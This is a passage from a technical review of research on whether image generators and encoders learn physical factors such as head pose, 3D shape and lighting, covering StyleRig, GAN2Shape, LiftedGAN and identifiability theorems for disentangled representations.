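| 2–3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 4–5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6–7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8–17 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Layers 0 to 3 work at resolutions of 4 and 8 pixels, so pose is again controlled by the coarse layers, and smiling by both the coarse and medium ones. GANSpace's purer rotation also came from the first three layers. One of these methods used labels, one used variance and one used a renderer, so their agreement about rotation is unlikely to be an artifact of any single method. Rotation should also be the face model's most reliable parameter, because facial landmarks constrain it well, whereas expression is harder to separate from identity, and lighting from albedo.

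### Does every face need its own direction?

StyleRig describes a simpler network that received only the desired change in the face parameters, not the current code, and returned a change to the code. This network could not deform the geometry of the faces. Tewari and colleagues concluded that the change to the code should depend on both the current code and the target parameters.

This is hard to square with InterFaceGAN, where one fixed direction rotated many different heads. It is also hard to square with the design of RigNet itself. RigNet compresses each of the 18 vectors to 32 numbers, appends the target parameters p, and computes a change that it adds to the code. StyleRig describes all of these steps as linear. Apart from a constant, the edited code ŵ is then

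```
ŵ = w + A w + B p
```

where A and B are matrices set by training. If the target changes from p₁ to p₂, the edited code moves by B(p₂ − p₁), whichever face w describes. The term Aw matters because RigNet receives the angle the head should end up at, so it has to allow for the angle the head already has. Tewari, Elgharib and colleagues (2020), in *PIE*, a follow-up that edits real photographs, mention that the face parameters are transformed before they enter RigNet. This could make the path through the code curve as the angle grows, but the path would differ between faces only if the transformation did.

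So the network that worked seems to have used the same direction for every face. The simpler network's failure may have had more to do with how it was trained, and StyleRig reports the failure only for its own settings.

### What failed to transfer

Some requests had no visible effect. When a user tilted the face model toward one shoulder (in-plane rotation), the generated head stayed upright. Many of the face model's expressions also did not carry over properly.

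Tewari and colleagues trace both failures to StyleGAN's training photographs. They examined F's parameters for 20,000 of the generated faces and found that almost all the rotation was around the vertical axis, as when someone looks left or right. Most faces were neutral, smiling or laughing, a range that up to three of the face model's 64 expression parameters can capture. The photographs came from Flickr, where few portraits show a tilted head.

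GANSpace supports this explanation. Härkönen and colleagues found components that rotate the head but none that shift it from side to side, which they attribute to the careful alignment of the training photographs. They also found combinations of features that StyleGAN2 did not produce. Adding wrinkles aged an adult's face but hardly changed a child's, and no combination of edits produced a masculine child.

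The 20,000 faces that Tewari and colleagues examined were images generated by StyleGAN, not the original photographs, and they also served as RigNet's training data. RigNet took its target parameters from other generated faces, so its training targets rarely included a tilted head. It might therefore have failed to produce one even if some unusual code would have made StyleGAN generate it.

### Is the fault in the generator, the editor or the reconstruction?

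PIE contains a simple test of the editing network, RigNet. After an edit, the method estimates the face parameters of the result and adds any shortfall to the next request. For example, if the head should turn 30 degrees but turns only 24, the next request is for 36. Tewari and colleagues found that this made edits more accurate. StyleGAN could therefore draw a face closer to the target, so at least some of the original errors came from RigNet.

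Finding a code whose picture shows a tilted head by searching directly, without RigNet, would not show that the generator has a latent factor for head tilt, because such a search succeeds too easily. PIE cites an earlier finding by Abdal and colleagues that a StyleGAN trained only on human faces can reproduce a picture of a cat if all 9,216 numbers in the code are free to vary.

PIE's measurements show that a code can reproduce a photograph closely and still give poor results when edited. Image2StyleGAN, a method by Abdal and colleagues, finds codes that reproduce a given photograph as closely as possible. Its pictures matched the photographs better than PIE's, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel accuracy) of 31.2 against 30.0 decibels. But after RigNet changed the pose, the error in a face-recognition network's features was 275 for Image2StyleGAN's codes and 43 for PIE's.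 PIE first searches among single vectors w, which keeps it near the codes StyleGAN normally uses, and then lets the vectors for the 18 layers differ. A tilted head would be more convincing evidence if the search found it near those ordinary codes.

The reconstruction may also be at fault. RigNet's losses depend on what F predicts from the edited code, not on the image StyleGAN generates from it. If F attributed part of a person's skin colour to the lighting, a lighting edit could change the skin without any of the losses penalising it. Egger and colleagues showed that identity weights can often reproduce expressions, so F may also have mistaken unusual expressions for unusual face shapes. The generated faces would then seem to have fewer expressions than they do.

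One could check the reconstruction by rendering faces with known parameters, including tilted heads and rare expressions, and testing whether it recovers those parameters. This would work for the reconstruction network in PIE, which takes an image, but not for StyleRig's F, which takes only a StyleGAN code.

Successful edits also need careful interpretation. Tewari and colleagues trained RigNet to find codes that give the desired pose, so its success shows that such codes exist. RigNet's linear form also suggests that the codes for different poses of one face lie along a direction that other faces share. But moving along this direction might change more than the pose. The losses cover only the part of the picture that the face model can draw, and StyleRig acknowledges that hair and background may change during an edit. InterFaceGAN's pose edits also altered the person's identity, as measured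 by a face-recognition network. A good test of whether rotation is a latent factor of StyleGAN would be to add the rotation part of B to thousands of codes and measure how far each head turns and what else changes.

### Building the factors into the generator

Medin, Egger and colleagues (2022), in *MOST-GAN*, argue that methods like StyleRig and PIE are limited to the range of images that StyleGAN learned to make. They tested this on 100 photographs, using a separate network to estimate the head's angle after each edit. When the target was a head turned 30 degrees to one side, PIE's average error was 13 degrees. The error rose to 36 degrees for a 60-degree target and 81 degrees for a 90-degree target, so PIE barely turned the heads when the target was a full profile. Errors in the other direction were similar, though smaller at the extremes.

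Medin and colleagues instead build the physical factors into the generator. Four networks estimate shape, albedo, lighting and pose from a photograph. Two generators, one of them a StyleGAN2, produce the 3D shape and the albedo, and a differentiable renderer combines these with the lighting and pose to make a face. They first trained the system on 80,000 rendered faces with known parameters, then on real photographs. A separate model adds the hair, and a final network makes the picture more realistic. The angular errors at 30, 60 and 90 degrees were 5, 4 and 7 degrees respectively.

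This is better for editing portraits, but the head turns accurately because a renderer turns it, so the result is weak evidence of what a generator learns without one. The edits that StyleRig and PIE could not make are part of the evidence about what StyleGAN learned.

Separate components also don't guarantee that each factor is assigned to the right component. Medin and colleagues report that their model attributes skin colour mostly to the lighting, because the face model that guides its albedo contains little variation in skin tone. It also sometimes puts wrinkles into the albedo, because its shape generator tends to produce smooth surfaces. The rendered face can match the photograph in both cases, so the design has not removed the ambiguities of the fit.

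### Newer generators

Diffusion models have made this kind of study harder. *SCALEX* (2025) points to their many steps and multiple inputs, such as a text prompt. Some editing methods have to recompute their changes at every step, so they produce no reusable vector. Others find the dominant directions by PCA or from the model's derivatives, but a person still has to inspect and name them, as with GANSpace.

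Morphable models remain useful, mostly for controlling what diffusion models generate. *Towards Consistent and Controllable Image Synthesis for Face Editing* (2025) controls Stable Diffusion with pose and lighting parameters from FLAME and expression parameters from the Basel Face Model, because FLAME's mesh of about 5,000 points is too coarse to capture expressions in detail. *Diff-PC* (2026) replaces a face's pose and expression parameters, renders the new geometry and uses the rendering to guide a diffusion model. *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025) guides a diffusion model with rendered maps of surface direction, albedo and shading to generate training data for face recognition.

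Methods that give a diffusion model a rendering of a face don't repeat StyleRig's experiment. Given a rendering of a head turned by 30 degrees, the model can draw a person in that pose by following the rendering, even if it had no separate factor for rotation beforehand. StyleGAN had organised its code without any face model, so StyleRig's edits could reveal something about that organisation. An equivalent test of a diffusion model would leave its weights unchanged, give it no rendering, fit a face model to the pictures it generates, and check whether changing its activations turns the head by a predictable angle.

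## Do image generators trained on flat pictures contain 3D shape?

StyleRig took its 3D shapes from a morphable model built from scans. StyleGAN learned only from photographs, with no depth measurements, yet it can generate images of what looks like the same person from several angles. If those images are consistent with each other in the way photographs of a real head are, they contain information about the head's shape, and fitting a renderer to them should recover it.

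Pan, Dai and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Do 2D GANs Know 3D Shape?* with a method called GAN2Shape. They applied it to StyleGAN2 generators trained on faces, cats, cars and churches, and used no face model or 3D data. To compare views, the method must identify which changes to the latent code turn the object. InterFaceGAN found such changes with labels, and StyleRig found them with the face model. GAN2Shape finds them by starting from a very crude guess at the shape.

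### From an ellipsoid to a face

GAN2Shape describes a picture by four things: a depth map d, which gives the distance to the surface at each pixel, an albedo image a, a viewpoint v (three rotation angles and three shifts) and a light direction l. A separate network estimates each of them. The renderer then computes

```
image = Π( Λ(d, a, l), d, v )
Λ:  brightness = (k_s + k_d · max(0, l·n)) · albedo
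Π:  move each pixel to where its surface point appears from viewpoint v
```

Here n is the direction the surface faces at a pixel, computed from the depth map. The ambient light has strength k_s, and the lamp has strength k_d. This renderer treats every surface as matte, though a later method, *GAN2X*, also recovers how shiny a surface is.

Starting from one generated face, the method goes through three steps:

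1. It sets the depth map to an ellipsoid that faces the camera, with light from the front, and trains only the albedo network until the rendering matches the picture. The result is a face painted on an egg. From the front it looks right.
2. It renders the egg from random viewpoints and under random lights, which produces distorted faces with odd shadows. An encoder network then learns how to change the latent code so that StyleGAN2's picture resembles each rendering. StyleGAN2 normally draws faces, not painted eggs, so its closest picture tends to be a natural face turned and lit in roughly the same way.
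3. It fits the renderer to StyleGAN2's pictures. All of them have to share one depth map and one albedo image, but each gets its own viewpoint and light. The method estimates these afresh because StyleGAN2's head may not have turned exactly as far as the egg.

The new shape then replaces the ellipsoid and the steps start again. Most of the experiments used four such cycles.

The generator can correct the shape in the second step. Suppose the egg places the tip of the nose 9 centimetres in front of the head's axis of rotation, while the correct distance is 11. When the head turns by 20 degrees, the tip moves 3.1 centimetres sideways in the rendered egg. If StyleGAN2 draws turned noses correctly, the tip moves 3.8 centimetres in its picture, and the fit has to move the nose forward to match. Turning the whole head further would also shift the tip, but would put the eyes and mouth in the wrong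 place. Stretching the whole face in depth and turning it less would match the picture better, because of the bas-relief ambiguity.

### How accurate are the shapes?

To measure the errors, Pan and colleagues needed faces of known depth, so they used images rendered from the Basel Face Model and a StyleGAN2 trained on 160,000 of these images. They trained GAN2Shape's networks together on 200 of the 160,000 for eight cycles. Then, for each of 500 test images, they searched for a latent code that reproduced the image and ran one more cycle on that image.

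| Method | Assumes symmetry | Depth error (× 10⁻²) | Error in surface direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the true depths | no | 0.419 | 10.8° |
| GAN2Shape | yes | 0.756 | 14.8° |
| Unsup3d | yes | 0.807 | 16.3° |
| GAN2Shape | no | 1.023 | 17.1° |
| Unsup3d | no | 1.334 | 33.8° |
| The average true depth, used for every face | – | 1.978 | 23.0° |
| A flat surface | – | 2.723 | 43.2° |

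The depth error ignores the overall scale of the distances. GAN2Shape builds on Unsup3d, which Wu and colleagues published in 2020. Unsup3d uses the same renderer and design for the four networks, but it learns from separate pictures of different faces and has no generator to supply more views. Instead, it assumes that faces are roughly symmetric, so the mirror image of a picture can serve as a second view.

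With the symmetry assumption, GAN2Shape's depth error is only 6% lower than Unsup3d's. Without it, GAN2Shape's error is 23% lower, and Unsup3d's surface directions are less accurate than those of an average face. The generator's extra views seem to provide some of the information that Unsup3d gets from symmetry. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of those views, because GAN2Shape also uses the ellipsoid and drew its random viewpoints from statistics that Unsup3d's viewpoint network had estimated.

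### Does the shape come from the generator or from the fit?

GAN2Shape recovers faces about as accurately from other starting shapes as from its original ellipsoid, so its final shape is not just a refined version of the starting one. Pan and colleagues tested this because a smooth, symmetric ellipsoid already resembles a head, and the method's success on faces might have come mainly from that built-in choice. The depth error was 0.756 with the original ellipsoid, 0.775 when they shifted it by a quarter of the image's width, and 0.764 when they halved its height. It was 0.769 when they started from a shape that joined an ellipsoid on the left half to a sphere on the right.

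Starting from a flat shape raised the error to 1.021. When a flat surface turns, the picture on it only gets narrower, and when the light moves, the whole surface brightens or darkens evenly. These renderings therefore give the encoder little information about how a turned or side-lit face should look. The error was still about half that of using the average face for every image, so the rest of the method, including symmetry, recovered a good deal of the shape.

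These numbers come from networks that were trained on 200 faces together, which may have made them less sensitive to changes in the ellipsoid. When Pan and colleagues fitted single faces without this joint training, shifting the ellipsoid far also made the result worse.

An independent replication found that the results depended more strongly on the starting shape. In *[Re] Replicating and Improving GAN2Shape Through Novel Shape Priors and Training Steps*, Galatolo and Nilsson (2022) fitted one car with no starting shape. The rendering matched the picture very well, but the depth map was extremely noisy. Faces photographed from the side came out shaped as if the camera had been in front of them, and the noses of some cats lay level with the rest of the face. Starting instead from a smoothed box cut to the object's outline produced better noses, and a starting shape based on how confidently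 another network assigned each pixel to the object worked for a face seen from the side. They judged all of this by eye, on a small number of pictures, but it suggests that the generator's views often don't constrain the fit enough to keep the starting shape from affecting the result.

The depth error also depends on the generator. Pan and colleagues repeated the test with generators trained on fewer images, and kept the starting shape and renderer the same. The error rose only from 0.756 to 0.794 when they cut the training set from 160,000 images to 3,000, but it reached 0.945 with 1,000 images, where the generator's pictures began to deteriorate. However, a poor generator may also reproduce the test images less accurately before the fit begins, so the increase may not come entirely from the generator capturing 3D shape less well.

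GAN2Shape normally lets its encoder change the latent code only in ways that StyleGAN2's own mapping network can produce. When an experiment replaced this restriction with a weak penalty on large changes, the error rose to 0.925, worse than Unsup3d's. Pan and colleagues explain that StyleGAN2's pictures can then keep the distortions of the painted egg. This fits the earlier finding that a face generator can reproduce a cat if its code is restricted loosely enough. The generator can correct the egg's distortions only if its code stays close to the ones that produce ordinary faces.

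Most plausibly, the fit supplies a rough solid and the generator corrects it. That would also explain why GAN2Shape did poorly on horses, recovering only some parts, such as the rough shape of the head and belly. An ellipsoid is so unlike a horse that its renderings are a bad guide to how a horse looks from another side. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the horse generator's pictures are consistent in 3D.

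### Does the generator draw the same object from every side?

Pan and colleagues also compared rotating the recovered mesh with generating the turned head in StyleGAN2. They made 20 pictures of each of 100 faces, with the head turned from 20 degrees left to 20 degrees right. ArcFace, a face-recognition network, converts each picture into a vector, and the angle between two vectors indicates how much the identity has changed. The average angle between the vectors for the turned and frontal views was 28.9 degrees for the mesh and 39.9 degrees for StyleGAN2's pictures. Turning the head with directions from GANSpace and SeFa gave 41.2 and 41.8 degrees.

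StyleGAN2's score of 39.9 degrees probably overstates how much it changes the person. The mesh is a rigid object with a fixed texture, and it still scores 28.9 degrees. Much of that must come from ArcFace's sensitivity to pose and from flaws in the rendering, and the same sensitivity presumably affects StyleGAN2's score. The gap of 11 degrees is a better indication of how much StyleGAN2 changes the person, though still a rough one. Part of it could come from the encoder, which may have produced codes that change more than the pose. Interpreting the numbers properly would require the angle for photographs of a real person turning their head by the same amount.

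The test also doesn't measure whether the recovered shape is correct. A portrait printed on a flat card would look only 6% narrower if the card were turned 20 degrees, so it would probably get an excellent ArcFace score. A generator could also keep the face recognisable while changing the ears, the hair or the depth of the skull.

In *Image GANs Meet Differentiable Rendering for Inverse Graphics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that the first four of the 16 layers in a StyleGAN trained on cars control the viewpoint. Changing the code for those layers turned the car, and keeping it while changing the rest of the code produced different cars from the same viewpoint. They selected 39 viewpoint codes and sorted them by eye into 12 directions around the car, which took about a minute. They then trained a network to estimate a car's 3D mesh and surface texture from one picture. A differentiable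 renderer drew the mesh from two viewpoints, and the loss compared both renderings with StyleGAN's pictures of that car.

The training also adjusted the camera positions. Zhang and colleagues repeated it with a much more careful initial estimate of the cameras, based on several hours of marking points on one generated car. The two runs ended with nearly identical cameras. On average, their rotation axes differed by 1.4 degrees and their rotation angles by 0.4 degrees. Such close agreement would have been less likely if the car's shape had changed badly between views. The horse and bird generators were less consistent, because the animals' posture changed slightly along with the viewpoint. None of the three generators could show an object from high above, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of such photographs in the training data.

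Liu and Liu (2022), in *2D GANs Meet Unsupervised Single-view 3D Reconstruction*, also found that copying the viewpoint code from one car to another carried over some of the first car's shape. They reduced this by allowing the viewpoint code to change only along a few of the directions that SeFa finds. They then trained a reconstruction network on the generated views and tested it on real photographs of cars with approximate 3D models. The volume overlap between the reconstructions and these models rose from 0.679 with the copied codes to 0.702 with the restricted ones.

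In a separate comparison, Liu and Liu let the network give less weight to pixels it could not reconcile across views. The overlap was 0.702 with this weighting and 0.681 without it. So the generator's inconsistencies do measurable harm, but its pictures agree well enough to yield recognisable cars. With the restricted codes and the weighting, the network also did better than several earlier methods that had learned from real photographs, the best of which reached 0.670.

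### Rearranging the latent code

Zhang and colleagues then built a controllable generator from these parts. A mapping network turns a viewpoint, mesh, texture and background into a latent code for StyleGAN. With StyleGAN's weights fixed, they could separate viewpoint, shape and texture, but the background remained mixed with the rest. They therefore trained StyleGAN further, with a loss that penalizes differences between the requested shape and texture and those estimated from each new picture. Afterwards, a user could give one car the shape or texture of another, although changing the texture still altered the background slightly.

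The controls did not include lighting, because the mesh-estimating network had failed to separate it from texture, and reflections ended up as part of the car's surface colour. Other fits have the same problem, so this failure does not show that StyleGAN mixes lighting and surface colour.

In *Lifting 2D StyleGAN for 3D-Aware Face Generation*, Shi, Aggarwal and Jain (2021) left the StyleGAN2 generator unchanged and trained new networks around it. Their system, LiftedGAN, estimates the viewpoint and lighting of a face from its latent code. Another network edits the code so that StyleGAN2 generates the same face from the front in neutral light, and this image supplies the albedo. From the edited code, one network estimates a depth map and another predicts which pixels should move when the head turns. A differentiable renderer then reconstructs the face from these components.

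Training compares the rendering with StyleGAN2's original picture. It also turns and relights the recovered head, edits the latent code to make the same changes, and compares the new rendering with the picture StyleGAN2 generates from the edited code. At first this made the recovered faces too flat. Shi and colleagues traced the problem to StyleGAN2, whose heads did not turn exactly as specified and which could not produce varied lighting. They solved it as GAN2Shape did, by re-estimating the viewpoint and lighting of each edited picture.

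LiftedGAN relied heavily on symmetry. Its depth error was 0.435 with all the losses. Removing the comparison of turned heads, which uses the generator's other views, raised the error to 0.548. The error rose further, to 0.623, when the symmetry loss was removed instead, and the shapes were no longer reasonable. (These errors are on a different scale from GAN2Shape's.) Unsup3d, trained on the same generator's faces, reached 0.472 without controlling the viewpoint. The true depth of a generated face is unknown, so all of these figures measure agreement with another reconstruction network, which may itself be wrong.

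The depth figures also lack independent confirmation. In *[Re] Lifting 2D StyleGAN for 3D-Aware Face Generation*, Yılmaz, Kınlı and colleagues (2022) retrained LiftedGAN and largely reproduced its pictures, including the turned and relit faces. They could not reproduce the depth evaluation because its code was not available.

LiftedGAN can rotate heads further than StyleGAN2 can. When Shi and colleagues edited only the latent code, large rotations failed, presumably because few training photographs show heads turned that far. LiftedGAN's renderer can rotate the recovered mesh to any angle, so its views at large angles, like MOST-GAN's, provide little evidence about what StyleGAN2 learned.

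Both systems extract shape, texture and viewpoint from a generator, and LiftedGAN also extracts lighting, but this doesn't show that the generator computes these things when it produces an image. Shi and colleagues trained LiftedGAN's depth network for this purpose, so its success, like that of StyleRig's network F, shows at most that the information can be computed from the code. Zhang and colleagues' controllable generator is even weaker evidence about what the original StyleGAN computes, because they changed its weights. Their better evidence is that, before this change, altering the code in four layers was enough to turn a car.

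Even perfectly consistent views would not show how the generator produces them. One generator might compute how far the nose sticks out and use that distance to place and shade it. Another might have learned separately how each kind of nose looks with the head turned 10, 20 and 30 degrees, without representing depth. If both generators produced the same pictures, GAN2Shape would recover the same head from both.

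An intervention could help tell them apart. Suppose a researcher changed a few activations while StyleGAN2 was drawing a frontal face, then made the same change while it drew that face from the side and under a lamp on the left. If those activations encode the nose's depth, the nose should stick out further in the side view, and its shading under the lamp should change by the amount a renderer predicts for a longer nose. GAN2Shape and LiftedGAN change only the code that enters the generator, so they can't test this. Later work on diffusion models looked for depth in the activations.

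## When does training recover the factors that made the data?

Nobody knows the exact pose, shape and lighting in the photographs StyleGAN learned from. Researchers who train a network on rendered images do know these parameters, so they can compare them with the network's latent code. But if the network trains only on single images, there is little reason to expect each number in the code to match one of the parameters.

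Suppose a renderer draws discs from two parameters. The first, z₁, sets how far to the right the disc lies, and z₂ sets how bright it is. Both measure departures from the average, and they follow independent Gaussian distributions with a spread of one. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

```
u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2
u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2
```

Raising u₁ moves the disc to the right and brightens it, while raising u₂ moves it to the left and brightens it. The probability density of a pair (z₁, z₂) is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), and z₁² + z₂² equals u₁² + u₂², so u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of one. A second renderer that takes u₁ and u₂ as its parameters would therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities. No one could tell from the images, however many there were, which renderer made them, and a network with u as its code would fit them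 as well as a network with z.

Every picture here shows exactly where the disc is and how bright it is, though in other cases a single picture can leave size and distance undetermined. The only thing the images leave undetermined is which directions in the code should count as its axes.

The same problem arises without the Gaussian's round shape. If both parameters are uniform between 0 and 1, the pairs fill a square, and a rotation alone would turn the square into a diamond. But we can preserve the square by converting each parameter to a Gaussian one, rotating, and converting back. For example, the pair (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, −0.71), then (0.76, 0.24). The new pairs fill the same square evenly, and each new number depends on both of the old ones.

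### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that such a recipe always exists. If z has at least two components and they are independent, there are infinitely many invertible maps f for which

```
f(z) has the same distribution as z
∂f_i / ∂z_j ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j
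```

The second line means that changing any one factor changes every number in the new code. Suppose a method that learns only from images finds a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. Another renderer, with f(z) as its parameters, would have produced the same images, and the method would have found the same code. That code is completely entangled with respect to f(z), so the method would have failed to recover the second renderer's parameters.

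Disentanglement is still possible in practice, but it requires an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that suits the data. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether the biases in existing methods were good enough.

All six methods they tested train a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image into a short code, and its decoder redraws the image from the code. Training minimises the redrawing error plus a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution. The methods strengthen or extend this penalty, mostly to make the numbers in the code statistically independent. In the disc example, independence alone would not help, because u₁ and u₂ are as independent as z₁ and z₂.

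Locatello and colleagues compared each code with the true factors using six scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE | How often a linear classifier can tell which factor the experimenter held fixed |
| FactorVAE | How often a majority-vote classifier can tell which factor the experimenter held fixed |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | How much more the most informative number in the code reveals about a factor than the next most informative one |
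| SAP | How much better the most predictive number in the code predicts a factor than the next most predictive one |
| Modularity | Whether each number in the code depends on at most one factor |
| DCI Disentanglement | Whether each number in the code is important for predicting only one factor |

For the code u, the mutual information gap is zero because u₁ and u₂ carry equal information about the disc's position, and SAP is also zero. But position equals (u₁ − u₂)/√2, so a linear probe would read it perfectly. These scores measure whether factors correspond to individual numbers in the code, which is a stricter requirement than a probe being able to read them.

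The experiment combined the six methods with six penalty strengths, 50 random starts and seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 trained models. Four of the datasets contain simple shapes, cars or toys with recorded factors. The other three are versions of dSprites with random colours, noise, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background.

No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in a score, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random start, so a poor setting with a good random start often beat a good setting with a bad one. Measures that need no labels, such as the redrawing error, did not reliably identify the good runs. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing a setting by its score in one run and reusing it with a new random start. On the same dataset, this did at least as well as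 a random choice in 81% of trials. When both the dataset and the score were different, the figure was 55%, barely better than chance.

Some of these codes were well disentangled, but no interpreter could have picked them out without knowing the true factors. The ranges of penalty strengths were fixed in advance, so a particular method might have done better with other settings, though the theorem would still apply to it.

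### Learning from pairs of images

A network can do much better if its training data include pairs of related images. In contrastive learning, an encoder f turns each image into a vector. Training pulls together the vectors of two related images, x and x⁺, and pushes x away from randomly chosen images x₁⁻, x₂⁻ and so on. The usual loss is

```
−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σ_i exp(f(x)·f(x_i⁻)/τ) ) ]
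```

where τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near vectors from far ones. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that an encoder that minimises this loss recovers the scene parameters up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. They assume that

- the parameters form a vector of length one, and all directions are equally common;
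- the partner's parameters scatter around those of the first image according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a Gaussian on a sphere;
- different parameters never produce the same image;
- the encoder is flexible enough, training finds the true minimum, and the number of random images goes to infinity.

The proof has three steps. First, with very many random images, minimising the loss amounts to matching the distribution of partners around an image that the encoder's distances imply to their actual distribution in the renderer's parameters. Second, the match is exact only if the encoder preserves distances, because stretching one region of the parameters would make partners there look too far apart. Third, a distance-preserving map of a sphere onto itself can only be a rotation or a reflection.

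Pairs therefore rule out curved distortions, but they may not rule out a rotation by 45 degrees. Zimmermann and colleagues also proved a version for parameters in a box, where the shape of the scatter matters. A round cloud of partners looks the same after a rotation. If the partners instead follow a Laplace distribution, in which most parameters barely change and a few change a lot, the cloud has corners that point along the true axes. An encoder trained with the matching measure of distance then recovers each parameter separately, up to order, sign and scale.

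To test this on realistic pictures, Zimmermann and colleagues built a dataset called 3DIdent with the rendering program Blender. Its 250,000 training images show a coloured object above a coloured floor, lit by a coloured spotlight. Ten parameters give the object's position and rotation, the two surface colours, and the spotlight's position and colour. On 25,000 test images, they measured how much of the parameters' variance a linear function of the code explains (R²). They also paired each number in the code with one parameter and averaged the correlations.

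| How the two images of a pair differ | Where the codes may lie | R² | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian change of parameters | In a box | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Gaussian change of parameters | Anywhere | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Gaussian change of parameters | On a sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary image edits | On a sphere | 45.5% | 46.3% |

A network trained directly on the true parameters reached 98.7% and 99.3%. The first two rows differ very little in R² but greatly in average correlation. Without the box, the codes could be rotated by any angle, as in the disc example. The box probably helped because its sides indicate the directions of the axes.

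The last row is closest to normal practice, where the partner is an edited copy of the same image. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute its low score to the mismatch between the changes such edits make and those the loss assumes. The first rows are also limited as evidence about networks in general. The experimenters paired images with similar scene parameters, which nobody can do with photographs, so the choice of pairs gave the network information about those parameters during training.

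Video can serve as a substitute because neighbouring frames usually differ in only a few ways. On outlines of pedestrians from driving videos, with frames 0.05 seconds apart, an encoder that modelled the changes between frames with a Laplace distribution reached an average correlation of 77%, compared with 58% for one that used a Gaussian.

### Learning from class labels

Ordinary classification uses neither pairs nor the parameters themselves, but Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that it can still recover the parameters up to a linear map. In their model of the data, each class c has a typical parameter vector v_c of length one, and the parameter vectors of its members scatter around v_c according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution with concentration κ. The renderer must again give different images for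 different parameters. The network consists of an encoder f and a linear classifier with one weight vector w_c per class.

The main idea fits in two lines. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the first line, and the network's own output gives the second:

```
true log-odds of class c against class k:      κ (v_c − v_k) · z
network's log-odds of class c against class k: β (w_c − w_k) · f(x)
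```

Here β is a scale learned during training. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, reaches its minimum only if the two are equal for every image and every pair of classes. Each pair of classes then gives one linear equation relating the code f(x) to the parameters z. If there are enough classes and they spread out in every direction, the equations allow only one code for each z, which is a linear function of z.

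With simulated data and 100 classes, a linear readout recovered 99.8% of the variance for 5 parameters, 97.2% for 10 and 82.1% for 20. With 5 parameters and a much tighter scatter within each class, it recovered only 65.5%. Some violations of the assumptions did little harm. Recovery was 99.6% with a Gaussian scatter but 85.4% with a Laplace scatter.

Reizinger and colleagues then trained classifiers on standard datasets with known factors. In Shapes3D, a set of rendered rooms that each contain one object, linear predictions of the object's size had a correlation of 0.21 with the true size when made from raw pixels, and 0.99 when made from the representation of a convolutional network trained to classify. On photographs of a real robot arm, the correlations for the two position factors were 0.83 and 0.71, so the weaker prediction explained only about half of the variance. The researchers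 left out periodic factors such as orientation, because a full turn returns an object to its starting point, and a straight line in the representation can't loop back.

These results support the theorem less directly than they seem to. A label can identify only the factors that differ between classes. If mugs and bowls appear equally often at every position, position has no effect on the log-odds, and a classifier can discard it without losing accuracy. In dSprites every shape appears at every position, so the class vectors don't spread out in the direction of position, although the theorem requires them to. The network's code still predicted position with a correlation of 0.99, but the pixels already did so with a correlation of 0.92, so the network may have kept information that training didn't require it to remove. An untrained network would have been a stricter baseline than pixels. Reizinger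 and colleagues did include untrained networks in a separate test on ImageNet photographs, and could read some factors from them, such as whether a picture was unusually dark.

### What a linear map leaves open

When a code matches the renderer's parameters up to a linear map, it contains all of the parameters, and a linear probe can read each one. The same change in a parameter also moves the code by the same vector wherever it starts, so adding one vector to the code would turn every head by ten degrees, which no single vector can do in a curved code.

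But the researcher can't label any single number in the code. The match also gives no reason to prefer the renderer's own parameters to mixtures of them. In the disc example, a probe for "right and brighter" works exactly as well as a probe for "right". The person who wrote the renderer chose to describe discs by position and brightness, but R² would have been just as high if they had chosen mixtures of the two.

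Reading and changing a parameter can also require different directions. Suppose a network has the code

```
c₁ = z₁ + z₂
c₂ = z₂
```

A probe for position computes c₁ − c₂, so its weights are (1, −1). Moving the disc by one unit without changing its brightness changes the code by (1, 0). But adding the probe's weights to the code moves the disc by two units and darkens it by one. The two directions agree when the code is a pure rotation of the factors, so Zimmermann and colleagues' result on the sphere is more useful for interpreting a model than a result that holds only up to a general linear map.

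Average scores may also hide a missing factor. An average R² of 96.7% over ten parameters could mean that the code predicts all ten almost perfectly, or that it predicts nine perfectly and the tenth with an R² of only 67%.

The theorems also guarantee only that a suitable linear map exists. Finding it requires fitting it with known parameters, and a network trained on photographs comes without any. Comparing networks with each other is no substitute for these parameters. Reizinger and colleagues cite a proof by Roeder and colleagues that networks trained on such objectives learn codes that are linear functions of one another, but networks can agree in this way without any of them matching the scene.

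### A network trained on a face model

Han, Wu and Wu (2018) ran the comparison on faces in *Replicating Active Appearance Model by Generator Network*. An active appearance model is a 2D counterpart of the 3D morphable model. Ten numbers control the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, and ten more control the grey levels of a face in a standard shape. The program then warps this face to match the landmark positions. Han and colleagues built one of these models from about 200 frontal photographs, used it to generate 20,000 random faces, and trained a VAE on the images alone.

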